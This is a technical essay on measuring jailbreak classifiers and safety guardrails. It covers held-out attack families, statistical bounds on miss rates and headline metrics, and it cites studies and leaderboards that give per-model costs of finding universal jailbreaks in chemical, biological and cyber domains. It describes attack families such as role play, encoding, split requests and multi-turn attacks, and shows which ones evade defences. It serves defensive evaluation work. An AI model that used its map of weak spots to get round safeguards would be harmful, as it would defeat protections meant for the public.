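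The dates show that these messages weren't in the training data, but the techniques may not have been new. One of the three is role play, which is among the oldest ways to jailbreak a chatbot. A tester should therefore check when each technique first appeared, as well as when the message was sent. The six threats also came from attacks that the guardrail had missed. Such a collection is useful for repairing a classifier, but it would greatly overstate the miss rate on new attacks in general. For a fair estimate, the tester has to collect attacks whether or not the classifier caught them.

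The other option is to write new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best guardrail overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that public benchmark prompts may have been in its training data.

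These percentages are accuracy figures, not block rates, and the share of harmless prompts differs greatly between the two sets. According to Young's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that rarely flags anything classifies nearly all harmless prompts correctly, which raises its accuracy much more on the public set than on the new one. Its accuracy would therefore fall sharply on the new set even if it caught the same share of attacks in both.

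Young also gives each guardrail's accuracy on harmful prompts over the whole test, which makes it possible to work out approximate block rates. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, caught 21.8% of 935 attacks, or about 204. It was right on 36 of the new prompts, of which at most ten were harmless, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 new attacks. The rest of the 204 must be among the 800 public attacks. The same calculation for three other guardrails gives:

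| Guardrail | Published accuracy, public → new | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The fall for Qwen3Guard is real and about as large as Young reports. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the published gap of 26 points seems to come entirely from the two sets' different shares of harmless prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the attacks in both.

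The miss rate on new attacks, at a fixed false positive rate, is a better criterion for choosing a guardrail than the gap in performance between familiar and new attacks. A guardrail that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Young recommends generalisation as the main criterion and ranks IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first, with a gap of only 6.5 points. But that model caught only about half of the attacks in either set and wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts.

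### New prompts or harder prompts?

It is still unclear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse on Young's new attacks, which differ from the public ones in more than age. According to Young, the public benchmark prompts tend to ask openly for something harmful, such as a script to take over someone's computer. Most of the new ones have a plausible professional setting. In one example, the user claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to a company's vendor database.

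Prompts like that would be difficult even for a classifier that had seen many of them, because an honest employee could send nearly the same message. Young found an error rate of 96.8% on the 28 business prompts across all the guardrails. Young also wrote the new prompts with particular weaknesses in mind, which probably made them harder than an average new attack. Young acknowledges that the drop could reflect a different kind of prompt rather than memorised benchmarks.

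Two further sets of prompts would help to separate these explanations:

- new prompts that ask openly for something harmful, in the style of the public benchmarks. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of these, memorised prompts would be an unlikely explanation for its high public score;
- older, published prompts with a professional setting. If it missed most of these too, the setting would be a better explanation than novelty.

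Only about 20 of Young's new attacks are openly harmful or direct attempts to override instructions, which is too few to settle the question.

A tester can also keep the requests the same and change only the disguise. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) took 100 plainly worded harmful requests and made three disguised versions of each, using an encoding, computer code and a template. Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain requests and did substantially worse on the 300 disguised ones. Harder subject matter can't explain the drop, because the requests were the same. But a small classifier may be unable to decode an encoding however many examples it has seen, so the test doesn't show whether a disguise worked because it was new to the classifier or because it was difficult. Only a developer can test that directly, by training the classifier with and without examples of the disguise and comparing the results.

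The evidence from Young therefore supports only the conclusion that a guardrail with excellent results on public attacks can miss most attacks of another kind. That is enough reason for a buyer not to rely on the public score, whether or not contamination caused the difference.

### What a near-perfect result means

Some studies find almost no loss on unseen types. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a small language model, BERT, to recognise jailbreaks that people had shared online. It caught 98.3% of jailbreaks when training and test prompts came from the same types. They then held out five types in turn:

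| Held-out type | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The model should act as a superior model | 100% |
| The model should enter an unrestricted "sudo" mode | 100% |
| The model should simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| The model should play a character | 96% |
| The model has a moral duty to answer | 92% |

The top three attack types belong to one group, which Hawkins and colleagues call privilege escalation. They attribute the near-perfect results on these types to the fact that the other two remained in training whenever one was held out. Results were worst on the moral appeal, which they consider the most distinct type.

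Some near-copies may also have stayed in the training data. People had labelled only part of the collection by type, so Hawkins and colleagues used classifiers to label the rest. They report only that these classifiers were more than 80% accurate. Any mislabelled prompt would have ended up on the wrong side of the split.

Chu and colleagues' taxonomy would put all five types in a single family, human-written prompts from the internet. Such prompts share many words, including "OpenAI", "ethical" and "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak character. A classifier that had learned these words could recognise all five types and still miss every encoded request. Hawkins and colleagues left out non-English prompts and random-looking strings, so their results don't show how well a classifier would handle either.

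Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report an even better result for a different problem, detecting users who are trying to extract an application's hidden instructions. They held out each of four attack families from both training and validation, and kept the harmless prompts for training, validation and testing separate. Their detector, AdvGuard, caught 100% of the attacks in three families and 99.9% in the fourth, an average of 99.98%, with no false positives.

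AdvGuard's design suggests why. It links each of a user's messages to the most similar earlier one, and its final classifier examines the pattern of links rather than the wording. Attacks in all four families send many variations of the same question, so they leave similar patterns. AdvGuard has learned something that carries over from one family to another, and it should also work on a fifth family that keeps rephrasing its questions. It would have much less evidence to use if an attacker needed only one message or spread the messages over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues exclude coordinated accounts from the attacks they consider.

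The held-out test was probably also easier than the main one. The main test used streams of attacks mixed with harmless messages, and AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages. The held-out test used ready-made groups of linked messages, half of them attacks.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides the best evidence that a defence can generalise across very different attack families. Its method adjusts parts of the main model so that it refuses attacks, rather than adding a separate classifier. After training on plain harmful requests alone, with no jailbreaks, the model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised strings to the training data raised this only to 96.58%. False refusals were about the same in both cases.

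One possible explanation is that the main model can already identify what the user is asking for, and the training only has to make it refuse. Resemblance between families is an unlikely explanation, since a plain request looks nothing like one with a machine-optimised string attached. Both figures are averages over several attacks, so they could hide a family that the method handles badly.

Results for HiveTraceGuard-Pro show how much an unseen attack's resemblance to the training data can matter within a single test. Its developers altered harmful requests in eight ways, three of which were absent from training: informal rewriting, all capitals and all lower case. The classifier missed 30.7% of the informally rewritten requests, the highest rate of the eight. It missed far fewer of those in all capitals or all lower case, which closely resemble the random capitalisation in its training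 data.

A test family can be new to a classifier even if the training data includes a family with the same name. An earlier version of the classifier had trained on Russian text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, but the test converted a few characters differently. The classifier missed 67.5% of the test requests in this family. After the developers matched the conversions and adjusted the mix of training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. They changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from matching the conversions.

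A high miss rate on a held-out family is a useful warning as long as the family isn't simply hard to detect. A low one is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the classifier generalises or that the family wasn't very new. Four checks can help to tell these apart:

- Hold out the family's close relatives as well. Hawkins and colleagues could have removed all three privilege-escalation types at once.
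- Run a crude classifier that only counts words on the same split. If it also catches nearly everything, the families probably share vocabulary.
- Test harmless prompts in the same format. If the classifier flags harmless role play as often as harmful role play, it has learned the format.
- Measure how far the held-out family is from the known ones.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, offer a way to do the last of these. They define an attack source as one attack method used against one model. For each known source, they calculate the centre of its prompts in the model's internal state and how widely the prompts spread around it. They then compare a new prompt with n other examples from that source:

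p = (1 + number of the n examples at least as far from the centre as the new prompt) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 examples are at least as far out, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p means the prompt would be unusual for that source. A prompt counts as new only if p is small for every known source, since otherwise it may belong to one of them.

Qian and colleagues used this measure to build two monitors that detect when a stream of attacks comes from an unseen source, and set the alarm thresholds using known sources only. One monitor uses only recent prompts and detected 46% of unseen sources. The other accumulates evidence over the whole stream and detected 65%. Some of the missed sources may have been too similar to a known one, though the monitors may also not have been sensitive enough to tell them apart. A developer could publish the typical p for each held-out family next to its miss rate, so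 that readers can see whether the family was a new technique or a variation on one the classifier was trained on.

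## Sample sizes, uncertainty and the headline figure

Dividing a test into families leaves fewer attacks in each, so a family's miss rate is less certain than the overall miss rate. Suppose a developer sets a classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then tests the classifier on 2,000 attacks from six families. Four families have examples in the training data. In these, the classifier misses 10 of 1,000 role-play attacks, 8 of 400 encoded ones, 9 of 300 translated ones and 10 of 200 that carry a machine-optimised string. The developer kept the other two families out of training and tuning. In those, the classifier misses 27 of 60 attacks that split the request into pieces and 28 of 40 multi-turn attacks.

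The aggregate block rate is 95.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 94.4% to 96.2%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. This narrow interval applies to this particular mix of attacks, 95% of which came from known families. The classifier blocked 98.1% of attacks from known families and 45% of those from held-out families.

### How many attacks a family needs

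The simplest case is a family with no misses. If the true miss rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Attempts, all blocked | The true miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
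| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A developer who wants to claim a miss rate below 1% needs 299 attack attempts with no misses. One miss raises the requirement to 473 attempts, and two raise it to 628. The tester should fix the number of attempts in advance, because someone who keeps adding attacks until the bound drops below 1% will get there by luck too often. Several categories in Young's test of guardrails had only ten prompts, too few to support any useful claim even if a guardrail caught all ten.

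Each of these bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a report on twelve families has twelve bounds. If the true miss rate is exactly 1% in all twelve families, there is a 46% chance that at least one will have no misses in 299 attempts and the developer will wrongly list it as below 1%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of families. For all twelve bounds to hold jointly with 95% confidence, each family needs 546 attempts without a miss, or 6,552 in total. The correction works even if the results in different families are related.

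A developer can skip the correction by making only one claim, that every family's miss rate is below 1%, and making it only if the classifier misses none of the 299 attempts in each of the twelve families. If that claim is false, at least one family has a miss rate of 1% or more, and the chance of seeing no misses in 299 attempts from that family is at most 5%. The larger number of attempts is necessary when the report gives a separate bound for each family and readers can rely on whichever bounds look good.

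### Intervals around a measured rate

Most families will have some misses, and the tester then needs an interval around the measured rate. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of jailbreak defences, uses the Wilson interval:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured miss rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the multi-turn family, with 28 misses in 40 attempts, the interval is (0.748 ± 0.150) / 1.096, or 55% to 82%.

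The textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result for that family. But as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out, it performs poorly when a proportion is near 0 or 1, as most block rates for known families are. After 40 attempts with no misses, the textbook interval for the miss rate is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the classifier is certain to be perfect. The Wilson interval is 0% to 8.8%.

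The developer in the example ran too many role-play attempts and too few multi-turn ones. If the miss rates stayed the same, moving 300 attempts from role play to multi-turn attacks would barely widen the role-play interval, from 0.5–1.8% to 0.5–2.0%, but would narrow the multi-turn interval to 65–75%. Tests are often lopsided like this because adding another request to a role-play template takes seconds, while writing a good multi-turn attack takes real work.

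When two classifiers face the same attacks, the tester should compare them attack by attack. Suppose one misses 18 of 100 attacks and the other misses 10, and eight of the misses are the same attacks. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guardrails, looks only at the attacks that one classifier missed and the other caught:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (10 − 2)² / (10 + 2) = 5.3

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A test that treated the two sets of results as unrelated would give only 2.7, so the tester would miss the difference. Young compared ten guardrails, making 45 pairs, and so divided the 5% threshold by 45.

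### Variants of one template

All these formulas assume that the outcome of one attempt gives no information about the next. That is rarely true of jailbreaks, because testers often write one template and fill it with many requests. If the classifier recognises the template, it will probably block nearly all the variants.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

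effective number of attempts = actual number / design effect

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two variants of the same template. The correlation is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the classifier always blocks both variants or misses both.

Suppose a developer makes 300 encoding attacks from 30 templates, with ten requests each, and the classifier blocks them all. If ρ, the correlation between outcomes from the same template, is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The upper bound on the miss rate is then about 5.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent attempts would give. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 1,645 attempts of the same kind, or 299 templates used once each.

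A tester can estimate ρ from a family with enough misses:

ρ = (q − p) / (1 − p)

Again, p is the family's miss rate, and q is the miss rate on variants whose template has already produced another miss. If p is 10% and q is 55%, then ρ is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.5. If a family has no misses, the tester can't estimate ρ from it, but can borrow a value from a similar family, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count templates instead of attempts.

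Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. Tehabsim and colleagues' 500 SAA prompts all carried one harmful request. With a ρ of 0.01, they would give about as much information as 83 independent attempts. ISO/IEC make a similar point about biometric tests, where the uncertainty for a species depends on how many fakes and how many people the laboratory used. If a laboratory presses one gelatine finger onto a sensor 150 times, the result mostly reflects that finger rather than gelatine fingers in general.

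In the invented test, the interval of 55% to 82% for multi-turn attacks is right if each of the 40 attacks has its own script and its own request. If the attacks came from eight scripts with five requests each, and ρ was 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 13 independent attacks, and the interval would be 43% to 88%.

Some testers have too few results to estimate ρ. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) build jailbreaks by combining techniques, and they estimate the correlation between two jailbreaks from the share of techniques they have in common. A jailbreak made of techniques A, B and C and another made of A, B and D share two of four techniques, so their overlap is 0.5. If every pair among ten equally successful jailbreaks overlaps by that much, the ten count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, distinct jailbreaks. The correction is sensible, but the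 overlap in techniques is only a guess at the correlation. If all ten succeed only because of technique A, for example, they should count as one jailbreak rather than 1.8.

### Why the worst family looks worse than it is

Suppose a classifier has a true miss rate of 5% in each of twelve attack families, and a tester tries 100 attacks from each. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the highest will average about 8.8%. With only 20 attacks per family, the highest will average 14%. The highest measured rate therefore partly reflects chance, and measured rates vary most in families with few attacks tested.

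The remedy is to test the worst family again with new attacks and report the second result. Timm and colleagues do something similar when they search for jailbreaks. A candidate that succeeds on enough of the eight requests in the first round has to succeed again on 24 different ones.

A tester without time for a second test can widen the intervals so that they hold for all families at once, including whichever turns out worst. For six families, this means replacing 1.96 with 2.64 in the Wilson formula. The multi-turn interval becomes 49% to 85%, so luck can't explain much of this result.

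The gap between the two held-out families, 45% and 70%, would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if their true rates were equal. That is significant for a single comparison, but six families make 15 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.33%. The developer can confidently say that the classifier does far worse on both held-out families than on all four known ones, but should be more careful about ranking the two.

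### The finished table

Two sentences should stand above the table:

> At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the classifier missed 70% of multi-turn attacks (28 of 40; 95% interval 55% to 82%), its worst result among the six attack families. Multi-turn attacks were one of two families held out of training. The classifier missed 45% of attacks in the other held-out family and between 1% and 5% in each of the four families it was trained on.

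| Family | Status | Skill needed | Attempts | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | Known | Low | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5–1.8% |
| Encoding | Known | Low | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 1.0–3.9% |
| Translation | Known | Low | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 1.6–5.6% |
| Machine-optimised string | Known | High | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 2.7–9.0% |
| Split request | Held out | Low | 60 | 27 | 45% | 33–58% |
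| Multi-turn | Held out | High | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| All known families | | | 1,900 | 37 | 1.9% | 1.4–2.7% |
| All held-out families | | | 100 | 55 | 55% | 45–64% |
| All attacks | | | 2,000 | 92 | 4.6% | 3.8–5.6% |

The developer should add the false positive result underneath, for instance 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts flagged, with an interval of 0.8% to 1.2%. The developer should also note whether the attempts share templates. The aggregate can stay in the table, next to the family results it averages.

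### Averages as headlines

The same results can produce very different headlines:

| Headline figure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Aggregate block rate, as tested | 95.4% |
| Block rate weighted by real attack traffic | 97.7%, for the traffic assumed below |
| Unweighted mean of the families' block rates | 79% |
| Worst-family miss rate | 70% |
| Worst-family miss rate, low-skill attacks only | 45% |
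| Attacker's cost to find a universal jailbreak | Needs a separate test |

The traffic-weighted mean weights each family by its share of real attacks instead of its share of the test. Suppose 80% of the attacks on the product are role play, 10% encoding, 5% translation, 3% machine-optimised strings, 1.5% split requests and 0.5% multi-turn attacks. The classifier then blocks 97.7% of all attacks. This is the best figure for estimating how many attacks will get through next month, provided attackers don't change their behaviour. If multi-turn attacks grew to 20% of the total and role play shrank to 60.5%, the figure would fall to 84.2%.

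Developers also have trouble measuring the shares, since they mostly learn about the attacks that the classifier flags. In the example, multi-turn attacks would make up only 0.15% of flagged attacks, less than a third of their real share. Dividing each family's count of flagged attacks by its block rate corrects for this, but not for a family that the classifier never blocks, because its count is zero.

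The unweighted mean gives every family the same weight, so a developer can't raise it by adding thousands of easy role-play prompts. In the example it is 79%, which is low enough to show that something is wrong. But no family has a block rate close to 79%, since the classifier blocks at least 95% of the attacks in four families and at most 55% in the other two. The mean also depends on how the tester divides attacks into families. About 96% of its statistical variance comes from the held-out families, which account for only 100 of the 2,000 attempts.

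Some headline figures also include results on harmless prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores whole models by averaging the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals. As with the average error in the iris competition, very different models can get the same score. Fixing the false positive rate first, as in the invented test, avoids this problem and lets readers see the miss rate directly.

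### The worst family as the headline

The worst-family miss rate is the closest of these figures to what an informed attacker would experience. Adding easy attacks to the test doesn't change it. But it often rests on a small sample, as it does here, and one obscure family can determine it.

Using the worst-family miss rate as the headline figure also gives companies that compete on it a reason to stop looking for failures, because testing another family can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. If the developer had tested only the four known families, the same classifier would have had a rate of 5%. When two companies publish worst-family rates, the one with the higher rate may just have tested more families.

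Success rates can also vary widely within an attack family. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a secret code, using 100 harmful requests against Mistral-7B with no classifier in place. The best setting succeeded on 81% of the requests, the average setting succeeded on 16%, and every request succeeded with at least one setting. A tester could honestly report 81%, 16% or 100% for the same attack. The third measure, the share of requests that succeed with at least one setting, can rise but not fall as the tester tries more settings.

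The penalty for testing more families is easy to reduce. Buyers can compare two classifiers on the families that both companies tested. A standards body could also set a minimum list of families for the headline figure, with results for any extra families reported separately. Each company should publish the number of families and variants it tried, so that readers can take the thoroughness of the test into account when they compare results.

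Another option is to report the worst family within each tier of attack potential, as the biometric standard does with APCER. In the example, the low-skill figure is 45%, from split requests, and the figure for attackers of any skill is 70%. Testing ten more expert techniques can't make the low-skill figure worse, so developers have less reason to avoid testing them. The two figures also help with different decisions, since a company may accept some risk from a few experts that it would not accept from anyone who can paste a prompt.

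This requires someone to assign the tiers. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. Only the last measures what the attacker needs, so a developer who used the combined rating as a tier would group difficult attacks with harmless ones. The developer also has to revise the tiers whenever somebody publishes an expert technique.

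### From one attempt to many

All the figures so far are rates per attempt, but a patient attacker makes many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, ranks models by the chance that their safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, that chance for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second.

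Real attempts don't follow such a neat pattern. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to the small model Llama 2, asking for 100 responses to each. A judge model scored how specific and convincing each response was. It found no successes when Llama 2 answered each request once, but after 100 tries it found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent, so the judge may also have made mistakes that repeated tries magnified.

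The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt led one that uses nested fiction by 32 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues then limited both attacks to five responses per request, which gave the rewriting attack fewer than before and the nested-fiction attack more. The rewriting attack fell 50 points behind. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

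### What a universal jailbreak costs

The last candidate for the headline figure replaces the rate with the attacker's effort. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, measures effort by time. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, although the testers eventually broke every system. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how many dollars an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, which Timm and colleagues define as one that succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain.

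They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and these can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced tester put together another 500. They tested the complete systems that customers use, including safeguards, so the results are not miss rates for any classifier. A combination had to pass three rounds, with 8, 24 and then 72 requests in a domain.

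The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's combinations included 385 for Grok, 231 for Gemini, and none for the other two. Random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak found for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost of finding the first. They assume that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred:

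cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

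Cost has advantages as a headline figure. It accounts for repeated attempts and the main model's refusals. Outsiders can measure it without knowing what the developer trained on. Non-specialists can also understand the difference between $100 and $14,000.

The exact amounts are much less reliable than the ranking. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's average cost per jailbreak found in the cyber domain at $24, but the formula for the cost of finding the first one gives $206. If the attacker skips the eight-request screen, Grok's median cost across the five domains rises from $164 to $925. Padding the pool with attacks that never work would also raise the cost, because the attacker would have to try more candidates to find one that works. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

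The launch statement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". But $58 was the average cost of a jailbreak that worked in at least one domain, and Timm and colleagues found no jailbreak for Grok in biology.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the average cost of an attack, based on the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the share that would work is probably no more than 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. At that rate, a attacker who spent only a tenth of the money would still have about a 10% chance of success. The bound also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had tested ten times as many candidates without success, the bound would be about ten times higher for the same model. The bound therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

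In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed a third of the real successes in biology (20 of 60). If it missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge probably does better on the most effective attacks, since it detected biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, "none found" is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the judge missed 11% of successes.

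Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they consider especially effective against the strongest models. The dollar figures therefore apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random through fixed prompts. An expert would need far fewer tries against Grok or Gemini. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

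For a developer, the main drawback is that the cost of defeating a classifier doesn't show which attack family got through. Two classifiers could both cost $300 to defeat, one through encoding and the other through role play, and the developer would need the miss rate for each family to know what to fix.

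## Keeping the results current after release

A table of miss rates by family describes one version of a classifier, tested on attacks that people knew about at the time. Several things can make the table wrong after release:

- Attackers invent families that aren't in it.
- Attackers learn what the classifier blocks and change their prompts, so the miss rate rises within a family.
- Ordinary users start asking for different things, which changes the false positive rate at the same threshold.
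- The developer retrains the classifier or replaces the main model.

According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of work by the UK AI Security Institute and others, the number of people trying to get round a safeguard also grows after release. Someone is then more likely to find a weakness that a small group of testers missed.

### Fixed tests and determined attackers

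In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Testing with a fixed set of prompts therefore overestimates how well a defence works against a determined attacker.

In the invented test of six families, the classifier missed 8 of 400 encoded attacks, or 2%. Someone who works out what those eight have in common can write more like them, and may then get through most of the time. A high miss rate on a fixed test is more reliable than a low one, because an attacker can reuse the prompts that worked. Each report should include the date of the newest attacks in the test and whether the testers could see the classifier's decisions and change their prompts in response.

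### Testing in time order

If a tester splits a collection of attacks at random, some of the training attacks will be newer than the test attacks. A time-ordered test avoids this by training the classifier on attacks from before a certain date and testing it on later ones.

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random. About half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest techniques. The researchers gave each jailbreak a different harmful request.

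They then trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the other nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over that time. Retraining every week prevented the rise, even when the detector used its own verdicts as labels for the new prompts:

| Share of attacks missed | Never retrained | Retrained weekly, human labels | Retrained weekly, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of labelled data at the start, 0.1% false positives | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
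| One week of labelled data at the start, 0.3% false positives | 4.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

With only a week of labelled data, the detector's own labels were much less useful. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector missed 2.5% of attacks after retraining on those labels, compared with 2.0% without retraining, though Piet and colleagues ran that comparison only once.

The gradual decline probably reflects how similar the attacks were. All were single messages written by people, and each JailbreakChat template appears about 39 times on average, so a detector that retrains weekly will often have seen a template before. Piet and colleagues tried the weekly retrained detector on two families of machine-generated attacks that weren't in the collection. Of the attacks that worked on the main model, it caught only 10% in one family and 14% in the other. Testing in time order doesn't guarantee that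 the later attacks include a new family, so testers should report a separate miss rate for attacks from each family's first week or month.

The rise to 5.5% may be smaller than it would be in a real product, because Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it.

They also built a monitor that detects new jailbreaks by their effect. When a reply looks harmful, a language model separates the user's request from the text around it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and sends them to a small model. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the monitor counts the text as a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the working attacks in the two machine-generated families. It can find a family only after an attack has succeeded, but the developer can then add examples to the classifier's training data.

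### Patching a new family

A developer may have only a few examples of a new attack family at first. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether one is enough. They took a single successful attack from each of six families and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks per family that made other harmful requests. They fine-tuned the classifier Llama Guard 2 on these and set its threshold so that the system refused about as many harmless prompts as before.

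On average across three protected models, the patch cut the success rate of attacks from the same six families by 99.6% and that of altered versions by 93.6%. One altered version used a code that was absent from the training examples. The patch therefore covered more than the exact prompts, but Peng and colleagues did not test it on a seventh family or against attackers who responded to it.

*AdaptiveGuard* later tested whether a classifier still handled familiar prompts after updates for several waves of new attacks. Its classifier kept more of its earlier performance than versions of Llama Guard given the same updates. However, the system starts an update only when incoming prompts look unusual. In a comparison in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, it never reacted to two of six new threats, which were both types of misinformation in ordinary wording.

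Sangfor's own guardrail went through six updates in that study, one for each threat. The first five, which were for other threats, raised its F1 score on requests written in mathematical notation from 58.0 to only 68.7. The sixth added examples of that technique and raised the score to 97.0.

F1 doesn't show whether an update reduced missed attacks or false alarms. Sangfor's original guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The role-play update cut false alarms to 1.7% and barely changed the share of harmful requests caught, which rose to 97.7%. By contrast, the share of requests for help with gambling that were caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%. Reports on updates should therefore give the miss rate and the false positive rate separately, both before and after the update.

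Sangfor releases an update only if F1 reaches 95 on the new threat and drops no more than five points on any earlier threat. This is sensible, since training on one family can weaken detection of others. But the rule compares each version only with the previous one, so a family could lose four points in every update without blocking a release. The rule also omits threats that no update has addressed. After an update about misinformation, for instance, the score on a published attack that uses mathematical notation fell from 78.2 to 70.8. To catch such losses, a developer can compare each version with the best earlier one and include families not yet in the training data.

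### Reporting the delay

Sangfor's updates took 16 to 24 hours each, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times start when the company's security team confirms a threat, so they don't include the period when attackers were already using it. The team also collects at least 30 examples before an update begins.

To show how long users of an attack had an advantage, the developer should report four dates for each new family:

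- the first known use, in the product's logs or in public;
- the date when the developer confirmed the family;
- the release of the updated classifier;
- the date when a test on fresh attacks showed that the update worked.

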